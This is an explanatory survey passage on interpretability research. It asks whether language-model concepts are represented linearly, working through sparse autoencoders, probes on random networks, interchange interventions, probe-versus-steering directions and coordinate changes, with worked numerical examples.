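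The reply is weaker when someone uses a unit to detect a concept. Researchers at Anthropic distinguish a unit's specificity (how often the concept is present when the unit is active) from its sensitivity (how often the unit is active when the concept is present). Examples of texts that activate a unit can show only its specificity. The researchers also had Claude rate how relevant a concept was to each text in a large sample. They found some evidence that several units together represent a broad topic, so a monitor that watched only one of them could miss many cases. A model may also have a concept that no unit in the dictionary corresponds to, because the concept is too rare, absorbed or part of the unexplained error.

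### Why this can't confirm that concepts are linear

A sparse autoencoder's decoder can only add up directions, so the method returns a list of directions whatever the activations look like. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, the autoencoder may cover the circle with several units, each active on one part of it. Each unit would have a direction and might have a sensible name, but the list wouldn't show that the days form a circle.

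Sensible names are weak evidence that the method has found the model's concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The autoencoders' units could still score highly on an automated test of how well a written description predicts where a unit is active, even though few of them were stable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that methods of this kind can find interpretable features even when a model doesn't store more features than it has dimensions, so finding them doesn't show that the model uses superposition. Lewis Smith, in the discussion under *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, agreed that the claim that features are linear is separate from the claim that linear features are interpretable.

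Poor reconstruction could count against linearity, but a supporter of the hypothesis can always blame a dictionary that is too small or badly trained. Lee and colleagues note that without trying a non-linear alternative, nobody can rule out that it would do better. A fairer test would run linear and non-linear methods on the same activations, for a concept whose correct values are known independently, such as the board position in Othello.

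## Does a successful probe show that a concept is represented linearly?

A successful linear probe shows that a linear formula can recover a concept from an activation, but not that the model uses the concept. It is also weaker evidence about the shape of the representation than it seems, because a linear probe can succeed even on a wide network with random weights.

### A claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues turn their proposal that every claim specify a model, a location, a feature and a dataset into a formal definition, which keeps reading and use apart. The feature comes with a rule for scoring errors (the loss) and a tolerance ε. The model represents the feature linearly at that location if some matrix W and vector b satisfy:

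average loss(W·emb(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here emb(x) is the activation for input x, f(x) is the correct value of the feature, and the average is taken over the dataset. This part of the definition covers whether the model forms a representation of the feature. To determine whether the model uses it, the researcher also specifies how to alter the activation to change the feature. The model uses the representation if its output then changes as it would have if the feature had been different.

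One example is the claim that the smallest GPT-2 model represents whether a film review is positive. The location might be the residual stream after layer six, at the last token, and the dataset might be 1,000 reviews, half of them positive. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, a probe with 92% accuracy has an average loss of 0.08, which meets a tolerance of 0.1 but not one of 0.05. To test whether the model uses this representation, a researcher could shift the activations of positive reviews along the probe's direction and check whether GPT-2 continues "Overall, this film was" with negative words. The probe could easily meet the tolerance even if the shift doesn't produce negative words.

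This makes claims about linearity testable, but the formation part is easy to satisfy. If 90% of the reviews were positive, a probe with W = 0 that always answered "positive" would meet the tolerance of 0.1 without using the activation. A balanced dataset solves that problem, but a network that has learned nothing about reviews might still pass.

### Why a random network can pass

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) use a classical result on random features by Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht to explain how this can happen. A network's outputs could be random wavy functions of the input, such as cosines with random frequencies, none of which corresponds to a concept. But a linear probe computes a weighted sum of those outputs, and a weighted sum of enough random waves can approximate almost any smooth function, including one that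 gives the value of a concept.

The argument resembles the one for why larger opinion polls are more accurate. Suppose the concept's value equals the average of β·ψ(x) over all the random functions ψ that the network might contain, each with its own weight β. A network with d random functions contains a sample of them, so a probe can estimate the concept's value by averaging β·ψ(x) over that sample. If |ψ(x)| never exceeds K and the average of β² is at most R², the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. With K = 1 and R² = 10, a network with 1,000 functions has an expected squared error of at most 0.01.

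This requires the concept to be smooth enough for such weights to exist. It also only shows that a good probe exists, and a researcher with limited data might not find it. How wide the network has to be in practice is an empirical question.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where they knew the correct answers. Each data point was a pair of numbers drawn from a square. They used 256 fixed random cosines to turn each pair into an input, passed it through a small network and trained a linear probe to recover the pair. They measured the probe's success by its forward R², the share of the variance in the two numbers that the probe explains, which is 1 for a perfect probe. With random weights, forward R² was close to 1 once the network was about 100 units wide. Trained networks did no better at that width, so forward R² could not distinguish them from random ones.

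### Three further tests

The paper contrasts two arrangements that both allow a successful probe. In what it calls a linear world model, the activation is a linear function of the chosen factors plus a small remainder, so the square of number pairs appears in activation space as a flat sheet. In the random network, the sheet bends into a saddle. The probe still works because its output does not change along the directions in which the sheet curves.

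Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests that can separate these cases:

- **Reverse prediction** runs the regression the other way, from the factors to the activation. Reverse R² is the share of the activations' total variance that the factors explain linearly.
- **Spectral concentration** looks at the principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. It takes as many of the top components as there are factors, gives them equal weight and measures how much of their variance the factors explain.
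- **Transfer to new conditions** fits a probe on one kind of data and tests it on another. In the simulation, the probe saw only points near the middle of the square and had to predict those further out.

Reverse prediction showed the clearest difference. The random network's reverse R² leveled off near 0.2, although its forward R² was nearly perfect. At a width of 1,024, a network trained to report the two numbers reached a reverse R² of 0.99 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.78 without it. Both versions had a forward R² of 1.000. According to the paper, reading a number from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty pushes the numbers into directions with more variance.

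The other two tests became less useful as the network got wider. At 1,024 units, the random network scored 0.71 for spectral concentration and 0.89 for transfer, while the trained networks scored about 1 on both.

Reverse prediction tests a much stronger claim than the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose an activation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and two of them are the factors of interest. A probe recovers both factors perfectly, and each has its own direction, yet reverse R² is only 2/100, or 0.02. It would be equally low whether the other 98 coordinates held unrelated concepts or curved functions of the same two factors. The first case is what the hypothesis would predict for a model that represents many things. In the second, moving along one factor's direction would produce an activation that no real input produces, and steering might go wrong.

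A model can also get a low score when it encodes a factor faithfully along a curve, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge. For example, suppose a model's activation consists only of the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. The angle θ determines the activation completely, but a linear function of θ explains only about 30% of the variance. If the researcher supplies cos θ and sin θ as the factors instead, the score rises to 100%. The result depends on how the researcher expresses the factor, as it did with the labels for Othello discs.

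### Results on pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues applied the tests to six vision transformers, which process images. They generated 10,000 scenes, each with four people and two animals, and drew every scene in two styles, one underwater and one set in the American West. The factors were 12 coordinates for the positions of the people and animals. For each model, the table compares the pretrained version with a copy that has random weights.

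Twelve factors can explain at most as much variance as the top 12 principal components, so the table also gives reverse R² as a share of that maximum. The last column is the correlation between a probe's predictions and the true positions when the probe was trained on one style and tested on the other.

| Model (pretrained / random) | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of maximum | Transfer between styles |
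|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

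Probes on the random copies are fairly accurate, especially on the larger copies, so a forward R² of 0.7 alone would be poor evidence that a model had learned about position. But pretraining raises reverse R² about seven- to elevenfold and spectral concentration from 0.02–0.04 to 0.21–0.27. The models are still far from linear world models of these positions. Among the three DINOv3 models, the largest had the most accurate probes but the smallest share of variance explained by position, perhaps because a larger model represents more things besides position.

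Random networks can also pass the reverse test. On dSprites, a set of images of one simple shape against a plain background, the random copy of DINOv3 base had a reverse R² of 0.61, against 0.09 for the pretrained model. Position and size account for much of the variation between such images, so a network that hardly changes its input can score well. On 3D Shapes, a similar dataset, the raw pixels scored 0.84. A high score therefore doesn't establish a linear world model, although a low score rules one out for the factors as written.

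On photographs of celebrities with 40 labeled attributes, DINOv3 base and CLIP reached 28% to 36% of the maximum, compared with 7% to 11% for random copies. Kutluozen and colleagues expect that steering directions from models that fail these tests will work on familiar inputs and less well on unfamiliar ones, but they haven't tested this.

### Is it the same direction in different pictures?

A probe can also succeed on a mixed dataset when the concept has several directions, each of which works for one kind of input. *Do vision models know that three is three?* looked for this in 46 vision models, using ten changes of concept, such as two to three, clean to dirty, and dog to horse. The images came in groups that looked little like one another. The number three, for example, could appear as a handwritten digit, raised fingers, dots or rendered spheres.

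For each group, the researchers paired images that differed mainly in the concept and averaged the differences between their activations to get a direction. They measured the cosine between this direction and the differences for other pairs. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The cosines were significantly higher than those for random pairs in 99.1% of tests within a group and 52.2% of tests between groups. The paper calls this pattern "fragmented linearity".

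How well the directions transferred depended on the concept. The share of significant results between groups was 99.3% for dog to horse and 94.6% for young to old, but 46.9% for two to three and 18.3% for dry to wet. A photograph and a sketch of a horse both show its shape, whereas three fingers and a handwritten "3" have little in common visually.

Transfer also depended on the model. In a transformer trained to classify images, the direction from two to three failed to transfer in eight of the 12 combinations of groups. In a CLIP model, which learns from images with captions, it transferred significantly in all 12. Captions may help because they can use the word "three" for both fingers and spheres, but the study compared existing models, so it can't establish what caused the difference.

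The agreement between groups was statistically significant but weak. In the CLIP model, the cosines between groups ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and even 0.29 is an angle of about 73 degrees. Within groups they ranged from 0.51 to 0.74. The directions still had some practical value. The researchers used a direction from one group to classify images in another, and this worked better in models whose directions agreed more. But a researcher who found a direction for "three" from handwritten digits alone would have little reason to expect it to work on pictures of hands.

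### Swapping part of an activation

An interchange intervention tests whether a model uses the information a probe reads, which none of the previous tests shows. Researchers run the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and copy part of the source's activation into the base's run. If that part carries the concept, the output should match what the model would produce if the base had the source's value for that concept. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

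Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example that shows why it matters which part gets swapped. A network has to answer "true" only if two inputs, p and q, are both 1. It stores them in two neurons, rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The answer is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. If p = 0 and q = 1, the sum is 0.60 and the answer is "false". When both inputs are 1, h₁ is 0.60. Copying that value into the first run raises the sum to 1.54, and the answer is still "false". If h₁ represented p, the swap would have set p to 1 and changed the answer to "true".

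The network does store p, but spread across two neurons. Rotating the activation back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that are exactly p and q. If a researcher swaps the first coordinate and then undoes the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns it by gradient descent, adjusting the rotation until swaps have the effects that a proposed algorithm predicts. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, the new activation is:

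h_new = Rᵀ[(I − Π)R h_base + Π R h_source]

R is the rotation, and Π selects the rotated coordinates to copy from the source. The remaining coordinates come from the base, and Rᵀ rotates everything back. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that this method assumes the transformed activation divides into separate parts for the algorithm's variables, plus a part that has no effect on behavior.

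In the original method, the researcher chooses how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) instead tries several numbers, keeps the one with the best results, and scores the rotation on swaps that weren't used to train it.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. They found subspaces for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with an interchange accuracy of 100%. They also got 100% for a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in a single word, and the subspace was supposed to represent whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". Despite the perfect score, closer inspection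 showed that the subspace held the identities of the two words, not a judgment about how they were related.

### When any network matches any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, so it can find only flat subspaces. The underlying theory would also allow curved ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the rotation is replaced by any invertible function, however complicated. They proved that any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

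- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives correct answers for the task.

The assumptions suggest how a match is possible almost regardless of how the network solves the task. Every input has its own activation, so a complicated enough function can work like a lookup table that assigns the algorithm's values to each activation. Every output also has some activation that produces it, so the function's inverse can send each swapped combination of values to an activation that gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

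This also happened in experiments, including some in which the network couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues had language models from the Pythia family complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear, then chooses the other person. When they replaced the rotation with a small invertible neural network, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to trained models that were too small to have learned the task.

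Even a successful intervention can be misleading, because the success may come from the alignment function rather than from the model's representation. Researchers have the same worry about powerful non-linear probes. Some restriction on the function is necessary, since otherwise the test can't fail.

But the need for a restriction doesn't show that representations are linear. The theorem would still hold if models stored every concept along a curve. Other restrictions could also make failure possible, such as limiting the function's size or requiring it to work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues tested an alignment on names it hadn't been trained on, it failed.

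Sutter and colleagues did find some support for rotations. The largest Pythia model they used, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A rotation's interchange accuracy followed the model's ability fairly closely and came near 100% only at the end of training. The most complicated non-linear function scored nearly 100% throughout, so its score did not show what the model had learned. They were inclined to see this as support for linearity but wrote that they "cannot make this intuition formal". Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can partly learn the task itself.

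Restricting the search to rotations makes a success more informative. If swaps work on new inputs in a trained model but fail in a copy with random weights, that is good evidence that the model uses a roughly flat subspace at that location. The restriction also makes a failure in the trained model harder to interpret, because the concept may be missing or present in a curved form. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear functions when there is already reason to think the feature is linear. High probe accuracy alone is not enough reason, since random networks can produce it too.

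## Does a concept live in the space of contexts or the space of output words?

A probe and a steering vector for the same concept can be different vectors even when both work perfectly, because a concept could have a direction in either of two spaces. In its last step, a language model scores each token by taking the dot product of the context embedding λ(x) and the token's unembedding vector γ(y). Both vectors are lists of 4,096 numbers in the smallest LLaMA-2 model, but they belong to separate spaces, one for contexts and one for output words. Park and colleagues define a direction for a concept in each space, and prove that the direction in the word space acts as a probe and the direction in the context space acts as a steering vector.

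### One concept, two directions

The definition for output words uses counterfactual pairs, such as Y(0) = "king" and Y(1) = "queen" for the concept of gender. A concept W has the word direction γ_W if γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) is a positive multiple of γ_W for every such pair for W.

The definition for contexts uses pairs of texts, such as "He is the monarch of England, " and "She is the monarch of England, ". The second text must make a female next word more probable without affecting any causally separable concept. For example, if the next word is female, the probability that it is French must be the same after both texts. W has the context direction λ_W if, for every such pair, subtracting the first text's embedding from the second's gives a positive multiple of λ_W.

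The first theorem concerns reading. If W has a word direction, then for every text x and every pair of words:

log [P(Y(1) | x) / P(Y(0) | x)] = α λ(x)·γ_W

Here α is a positive number that depends on the pair but not on the text. The equation holds because the log-odds are the dot product of λ(x) with γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)), and this difference is α times γ_W by definition.

Suppose λ(x)·γ_W is 1. Given that the next word is one of the two in a pair, the model assigns the female word a probability of 0.73 when α is 1 and 0.88 when α is 2. The value of α affects how much more likely one word is than the other, but never which word is more likely.

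Park and colleagues suggest viewing γ_W as an "ideal probing representation" because, unlike a trained probe, it can't pick up correlations in a dataset. But it predicts only which of two words the model would output. For example, the text "She married the" is about a woman but probably makes "king" more likely than "queen", so this probe would give "male". Lee and colleagues point out that the formalization doesn't cover ordinary probing with labeled examples.

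*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that is closer to ordinary probing. When the question "Is the text written in English?" is added to a text, the model divides its probability between "yes" and "no". The text can be probed for this question if a linear function of the embedding of the text alone gives the same two probabilities. The paper proves that such a probe exists whenever the embedding of the text with the question is a linear function of the embedding of the text alone, plus a constant. This only has to hold in the part of the space that affects the choice between "yes" and "no". Under this definition, the concept is the model's answer to the question, which may be wrong.

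The second theorem of Park and colleagues concerns steering. Add a multiple c of λ_W to a context embedding. As c grows, the female word in each pair becomes more probable relative to the male one. Between two words that differ only in a causally separable concept Z, such as "queen" and "reine", the odds stay exactly the same. Both results follow from a lemma that relates the two kinds of direction:

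λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0

By the first theorem, adding cλ_W changes the log-odds for Z by αc(λ_W·γ_Z), which is zero, and the log-odds for W by αc(λ_W·γ_W), which is positive when c is positive. The lemma follows from the definition of the context direction, which requires the two texts in a pair to give the same odds for Z. The difference between their embeddings must therefore have a dot product of zero with γ_Z.

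A steering vector for gender must have a positive dot product with the gender probe and a dot product of zero with the probe for every concept causally separable from gender. It doesn't have to point in the same direction as the gender probe.

These two conditions determine λ_W, up to its length, if the word directions of W and d − 1 separable concepts together span the whole space. For LLaMA-2, d − 1 is 4,095. Park and colleagues studied 27 concepts, which is too few to find the steering vector by listing concepts and solving the equations.

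### An example with four words

Suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors and only four output words: "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1). "Queen" minus "king" and "reine" minus "roi" are both (1, 0), so this is the word direction for gender. "Roi" minus "king" and "reine" minus "queen" are both (1, 1), so this is the word direction for language.

The steering vector for gender, (a, b), must have a positive dot product with (1, 0) and a zero dot product with (1, 1). This means a > 0 and a + b = 0, so the vector is (1, −1) or any positive multiple of it.

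A context embedding of (0, 0) gives every word a score of 0 and a probability of 0.25. The table shows what happens when we add either twice the steering vector or twice the probe direction to this embedding.

| Word | Score after adding 2(1, −1) | Probability | Score after adding 2(1, 0) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.01 |
| queen | 2 | 0.44 | 2 | 0.10 |
| roi | 0 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.10 |
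| reine | 2 | 0.44 | 4 | 0.78 |
| **Female** | | **0.88** | | **0.88** |
| **French** | | **0.50** | | **0.88** |

Both vectors raise the probability of a female word from 0.50 to 0.88. The steering vector leaves the probability of a French word at 0.50, but the probe direction raises it to 0.88 as well. The probe's reading goes up by 2 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the probability of a French word has changed.

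The gender probe alone doesn't determine the steering vector either. If the word direction for language were (0, 1) instead of (1, 1), the steering vector for gender would be (1, 0), the same as the probe. To steer gender without side effects, you also need to know the word directions for the other concepts.

### Reading and steering LLaMA-2

The theorems are exact, but they assume directions that exist only approximately in a real model. Marconato and colleagues prove that the vector differences for two pairs of words are parallel, in the part of the space that affects the output, only if the log-odds of one pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other after every possible text. After "In chess, you win by checkmating the", a model should strongly prefer "king" to "queen", but it has no similar reason to prefer "man" to "woman", so it would be surprising if the two differences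 were exactly parallel.

Park and colleagues tested whether LLaMA-2 comes close enough for the predictions to hold. To test reading a concept from a context, they took 218 French and 214 Spanish passages from Wikipedia and computed the dot product of each context embedding with the French–Spanish word direction. As predicted, the dot product tended to be negative for French and positive for Spanish. The male–female direction did not predict a passage's language. The French–Spanish direction worked even though the passages weren't translations of one another and so differed in much more than language.

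The steering experiment used 15 prompts for which "king" was the most probable next word, such as "Long live the". Adding the gender vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but hardly changed those of "King" against "king". Adding a French–Spanish vector left both about the same.

The theorem covers only the odds within pairs of words, not which word is most probable overall. After "Long live the", enough steering made "queen" the most probable word and pushed "king" out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the strongest steering put "woman" first and "queen" second.

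Text pairs that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find, so Park and colleagues computed their steering vectors from the word directions, using an inner product chosen to merge the context and output-word spaces. The steering results therefore test the theorem and this inner product together. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) developed dual steering, which uses a linear probe to change one concept while changing others as little as possible.

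### Changing the coordinates

The numbers in a model's vectors are partly arbitrary. Choose any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector β, and replace all the word vectors and context embeddings with new ones:

g(y) = Aγ(y) + β

l(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x)

A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed (with its rows and columns swapped). The new score of each word is:

l(x)·g(y) = λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹(Aγ(y) + β) = λ(x)·γ(y) + l(x)·β

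The matrix A⁻¹ cancels A, so the first term is the old score. The second term depends on the text but not on the word, so it adds the same amount to every word's score and leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Park and colleagues note that the training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it can't favor one set of coordinates over another.

In the four-word example, let A turn each word vector (a, b) into (a − b, b). "King" and "queen" don't move, while "roi" moves to (0, 1) and "reine" to (1, 1). The inverse transpose turns each context embedding (a, b) into (a, a + b). The gender probe is a difference between word vectors, so A applies to it and leaves it at (1, 0). The steering vector is a difference between context embeddings, so the inverse transpose changes it from (1, −1) to (1, 0). In the new coordinates, the probe and the steering vector are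 both (1, 0), although the model's outputs haven't changed.

The list (1, 0) also had two uses in the old coordinates. As a probe, it remains (1, 0) in the new coordinates, but as a vector added to contexts, it becomes (1, 1) and still makes French words more probable. To convert the list, you therefore have to know whether it is a probe or a displacement (a step from one activation to another).

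Prices and quantities behave the same way. If a shop starts measuring flour in grams instead of kilograms, your quantity is multiplied by 1,000 and the price per unit is divided by 1,000, so the bill is unchanged. A shopping list and a price list both have one number per product, but adding the prices to the quantities would make no sense.

Marconato and colleagues examined the converse question of how much two models' vectors can differ if the models give the same probabilities after every text. Suppose the models have the same number of dimensions, and in one of them the context embeddings and the differences between word vectors each span the whole space. Then the models can differ only by a change of the kind above, with a matrix M applied to the contexts and its inverse transpose to the word differences. Word differences that are parallel in one model are therefore parallel in the other,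 and if a linear probe can read a concept in one, a linear probe can also read it in the other.

Without the spanning condition, the models can differ much more. Suppose each context embedding in the four-word model had a third entry, and every word vector had a 0 there. The third entry could be anything, including a curved function of the other two, without changing any probability. A probe might then find a concept in that entry in one model but not in another model with identical outputs.

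Real models are never exactly equivalent in this way, so the result can't fully explain why so many of them have linear directions. Marconato and colleagues also note that researchers often see parallel differences when they plot the whole space, which the general result doesn't guarantee. They suggest that the spanning condition may hold in practice, or that the architecture or training algorithm favors some of the equivalent models.

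### Why a probe isn't a displacement

Yao and colleagues distinguish probes from displacements in a way that applies to activations anywhere in a network. Steering vectors are displacements in the space of activations, V. Probes are linear functions from activations to numbers, and they form a separate space, the dual space V*. If a change of coordinates multiplies activations by a matrix B, it also multiplies displacements by B, but it multiplies probes by B⁻ᵀ so that their outputs stay the same. At the last layer, B is the matrix A⁻ᵀ from above, and the word directions are the probes.

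They then prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule turns probes into displacements consistently in every coordinate system, except the useless rule that turns every probe into zero. They argue the two-dimensional case as follows. Suppose such a rule exists, and let (a, b) be the displacement it gives for the probe that reads the first coordinate of an activation.

The change of coordinates that turns (x, y) into (x, 2y) doesn't affect the probe, which still reads x, so the rule must give the same displacement as before. But the change turns (a, b) into (a, 2b), so b has to be 0. The change that turns (x, y) into (x, y + x) doesn't affect the probe either, and it turns (a, b) into (a, b + a), so a has to be 0 too.

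An inner product makes a conversion possible, but the result depends on which inner product you choose. Using a probe's weights directly as a steering vector amounts to choosing the ordinary dot product. This may work well in a particular model, but the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that it will.

### What a claim should state

Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that a complete claim should state four things: the kind of object that represents the concept (such as a displacement, a probe, or a line or larger subspace), the procedure that finds the object, the property the claim attributes to it, and the permitted changes of coordinates. The last item explains the "group action" in their paper's title. A group is a collection of changes that can be combined and undone, and its action is their effect on each kind of object.

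These four parts have to fit together. Changing the coordinates and then running the procedure must give the same object as running the procedure and then changing the coordinates. The property must hold in all the permitted coordinates or in none. The permitted changes must include any that the architecture allows without altering what the model computes, such as certain changes inside attention heads.

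The paper compares three groups of changes. Each row of the table permits fewer changes than the one above, so more properties survive.

| Permitted changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Affine: any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Stretching one coordinate | Parallel differences and the dimensions of subspaces |
| Similarity: rotation or reflection, one overall scaling, plus a shift | Doubling every coordinate | Also angles and cosines |
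| Isometry: rotation or reflection, plus a shift | Turning the whole space | Also lengths and distances |

The procedure for finding a direction matters as well as the object. If you subtract the average activation for one group of texts from the average for another, the resulting direction transforms along with the activations under any affine change of coordinates. The first principal component may not, because stretching a coordinate can change which direction has the most variance.

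None of the common versions of the hypothesis needs an inner product, according to Yao and colleagues, but the usual evidence for them does. For example, whether all the gender differences are parallel doesn't depend on the coordinates. But when the differences are only roughly parallel, researchers measure how close to parallel they are with cosines or projections, which depend on the inner product.

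The paper applies this framework to published research, including a 2024 report by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a single direction controls whether language models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues found a vector by subtracting average activations. In one intervention they added it to activations, where its length matters, and in another they removed the activations' component along it, where only the line matters. Yao and colleagues accept that both interventions work, but they object that the results concern two different objects, a vector and a line, which Arditi and colleagues treat as one in their conclusion.

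*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which steers models toward truthful answers, handles the conversion more carefully. It multiplies a unit vector by the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. Doubling every coordinate doubles the standard deviation, so the added vector doubles as well. The method is therefore consistent under similarities, though using a probe as the direction still depends on the choice of inner product.

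These requirements mostly differ from those of Lee and colleagues, and both sets seem necessary. Two studies could use the same model, layer, feature and dataset, but if one reports a probe and the other a steering vector, neither result would confirm the other.

### Objections and replies

Yao and colleagues admit that stating all this makes some conclusions narrower and means some comparisons need an extra map between spaces. They reject the simpler policy of permitting only isometries everywhere, which would ensure that angles and lengths always have a meaning, because the architecture itself permits other changes in some places. This argument is good for the vectors inside attention heads but weaker for the residual stream, where those particular changes have no effect.

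Another objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles and lengths in that model are facts about it, even if other coordinates were possible. Yao and colleagues agree, but say that these facts describe the weights and how they were obtained, not the function the model computes. Before generalizing, researchers would have to show that the same geometry appears with other random starting values and in other training runs, which they rarely do. The objection still seems decisive for someone who only wants to steer one model, because they can add the vector and look at what the model writes.

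The last objection is that the framework only relabels assumptions that researchers already make. Park and colleagues, for example, had already stated which inner product they used and why. Yao and colleagues reply by pointing to a dispute over that work, in which Satvik Golechha and colleagues argue that directions in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly orthogonal anyway, so finding that two concepts are orthogonal may reveal little about what the model has learned. Once both sides state their assumptions, they can argue precisely about which inner product supports the claim.

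This reply shows that the framework can clarify a disagreement but leaves open whether it can settle one. The paper reports no new experiments, and it doesn't show that any of the results it examines would be reversed in other coordinates. Its strongest support is the proof about probes and displacements. Given that proof, anyone who uses a probe as a displacement, or the reverse, has to explain why the conversion should work.

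## At which layer and position is a concept found?

The main theorems about linear representations apply to a language model's last layer, but probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers, as Lee and colleagues point out in their survey. The theorems of Park and colleagues start from the formula that turns the context embedding into word probabilities, so they cover only that embedding.

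### Results by layer

The table shows some of the results in the survey.

| Concept | Models | Where probing or steering worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and toxicity (2023–2024) | GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT, Pythia, LLaMA-3 8B | Middle layers, with a decline toward the end |
| Locations of places, release dates of books (2024) | LLaMA-2, Pythia | Rises until about halfway, then levels off |
| Liberal or conservative perspective (2025) | LLaMA-2 7B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B | Middle layers |
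| Hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness (2025) | Qwen 2.5 7B, LLaMA-2 13B | Layer 15 in a model with 28 layers |

The 2023 and 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest, since GPT-2 came out in 2019 and the other models in those rows are several generations old. But 2026 studies of newer models also find that the middle layers hold information that the last layers don't.

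None of this contradicts the theorems, which concern only the next word. A text's political perspective may affect many later words but hardly affect the next one. The evidence doesn't always favor the middle layers. Accuracy for places and dates levels off in later layers instead of falling, so they may be about as good. Park and colleagues ran their tests at the last layer, so their results don't show whether an earlier one would have been better.

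Most of the non-linear representations in Lee and colleagues' survey, such as a spiral for numbers, come from the last layer. This is the opposite of what you would expect if the theorems explained where linear structure appears.

### Why the middle layers might be better

In 2025, Skean and colleagues drew on information theory, geometry and the stability of representations to propose an explanation for why middle layers often give better representations than the last layer. But a better representation isn't necessarily linear. If a curved boundary separated the activations for liberal texts from those for conservative texts, a linear probe might fail even though the activations were still useful. Lee and colleagues therefore regard it as an open problem why linear representations in particular are more common in middle layers.

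The last layers are worse for many concepts, plausibly because they have to prepare the next word. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) found a difference between language and image models that fits this idea. For each concept, they fitted a region around the activations of 50 examples. The region was a cone around the average direction, cut off at the lengths of the shortest and longest activations. They then took new examples, half of which had the concept, and measured what share of those inside the region had it. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the region doesn't separate the concept from anything else.

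In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average score over all layers was 0.79 for concepts defined by one or more related words and 0.57 for meanings that people had labeled. Scores generally fell toward the later layers, especially for the word-based concepts, but in several image encoders they rose sharply near the end. A language model needs to keep the current word less once it is about to predict the next one, whereas an image encoder's output has to describe the image.

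This is only indirect evidence about linearity. Two wide cones can overlap even if a flat boundary separates the activations inside them, so a concept with a low score might still be easy for a linear probe to read. The image encoders' scores also averaged only 0.50 to 0.55.

### Queries and keys

Most of these studies use vectors from the residual stream, but a researcher can also use vectors from inside an attention head. The head multiplies the current token's residual stream vector by a matrix W_Q to get a query q, and multiplies the vector of each token it can attend to by a matrix W_K to get a key k. The dot product q·k determines how much information the head takes from that token.

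Yao and colleagues point out that we can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix Λ if we multiply W_K by its inverse transpose, because:

(Λq)·(Λ⁻ᵀk) = q·k

Suppose two queries are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles and so have a cosine of 0. If we triple the first entry of every query and divide the first entry of every key by three, the queries become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine becomes 0.8. A key of (2, 1) becomes (2/3, 1), but its dot products with the two queries are still 3 and 1, and the model's outputs don't change.

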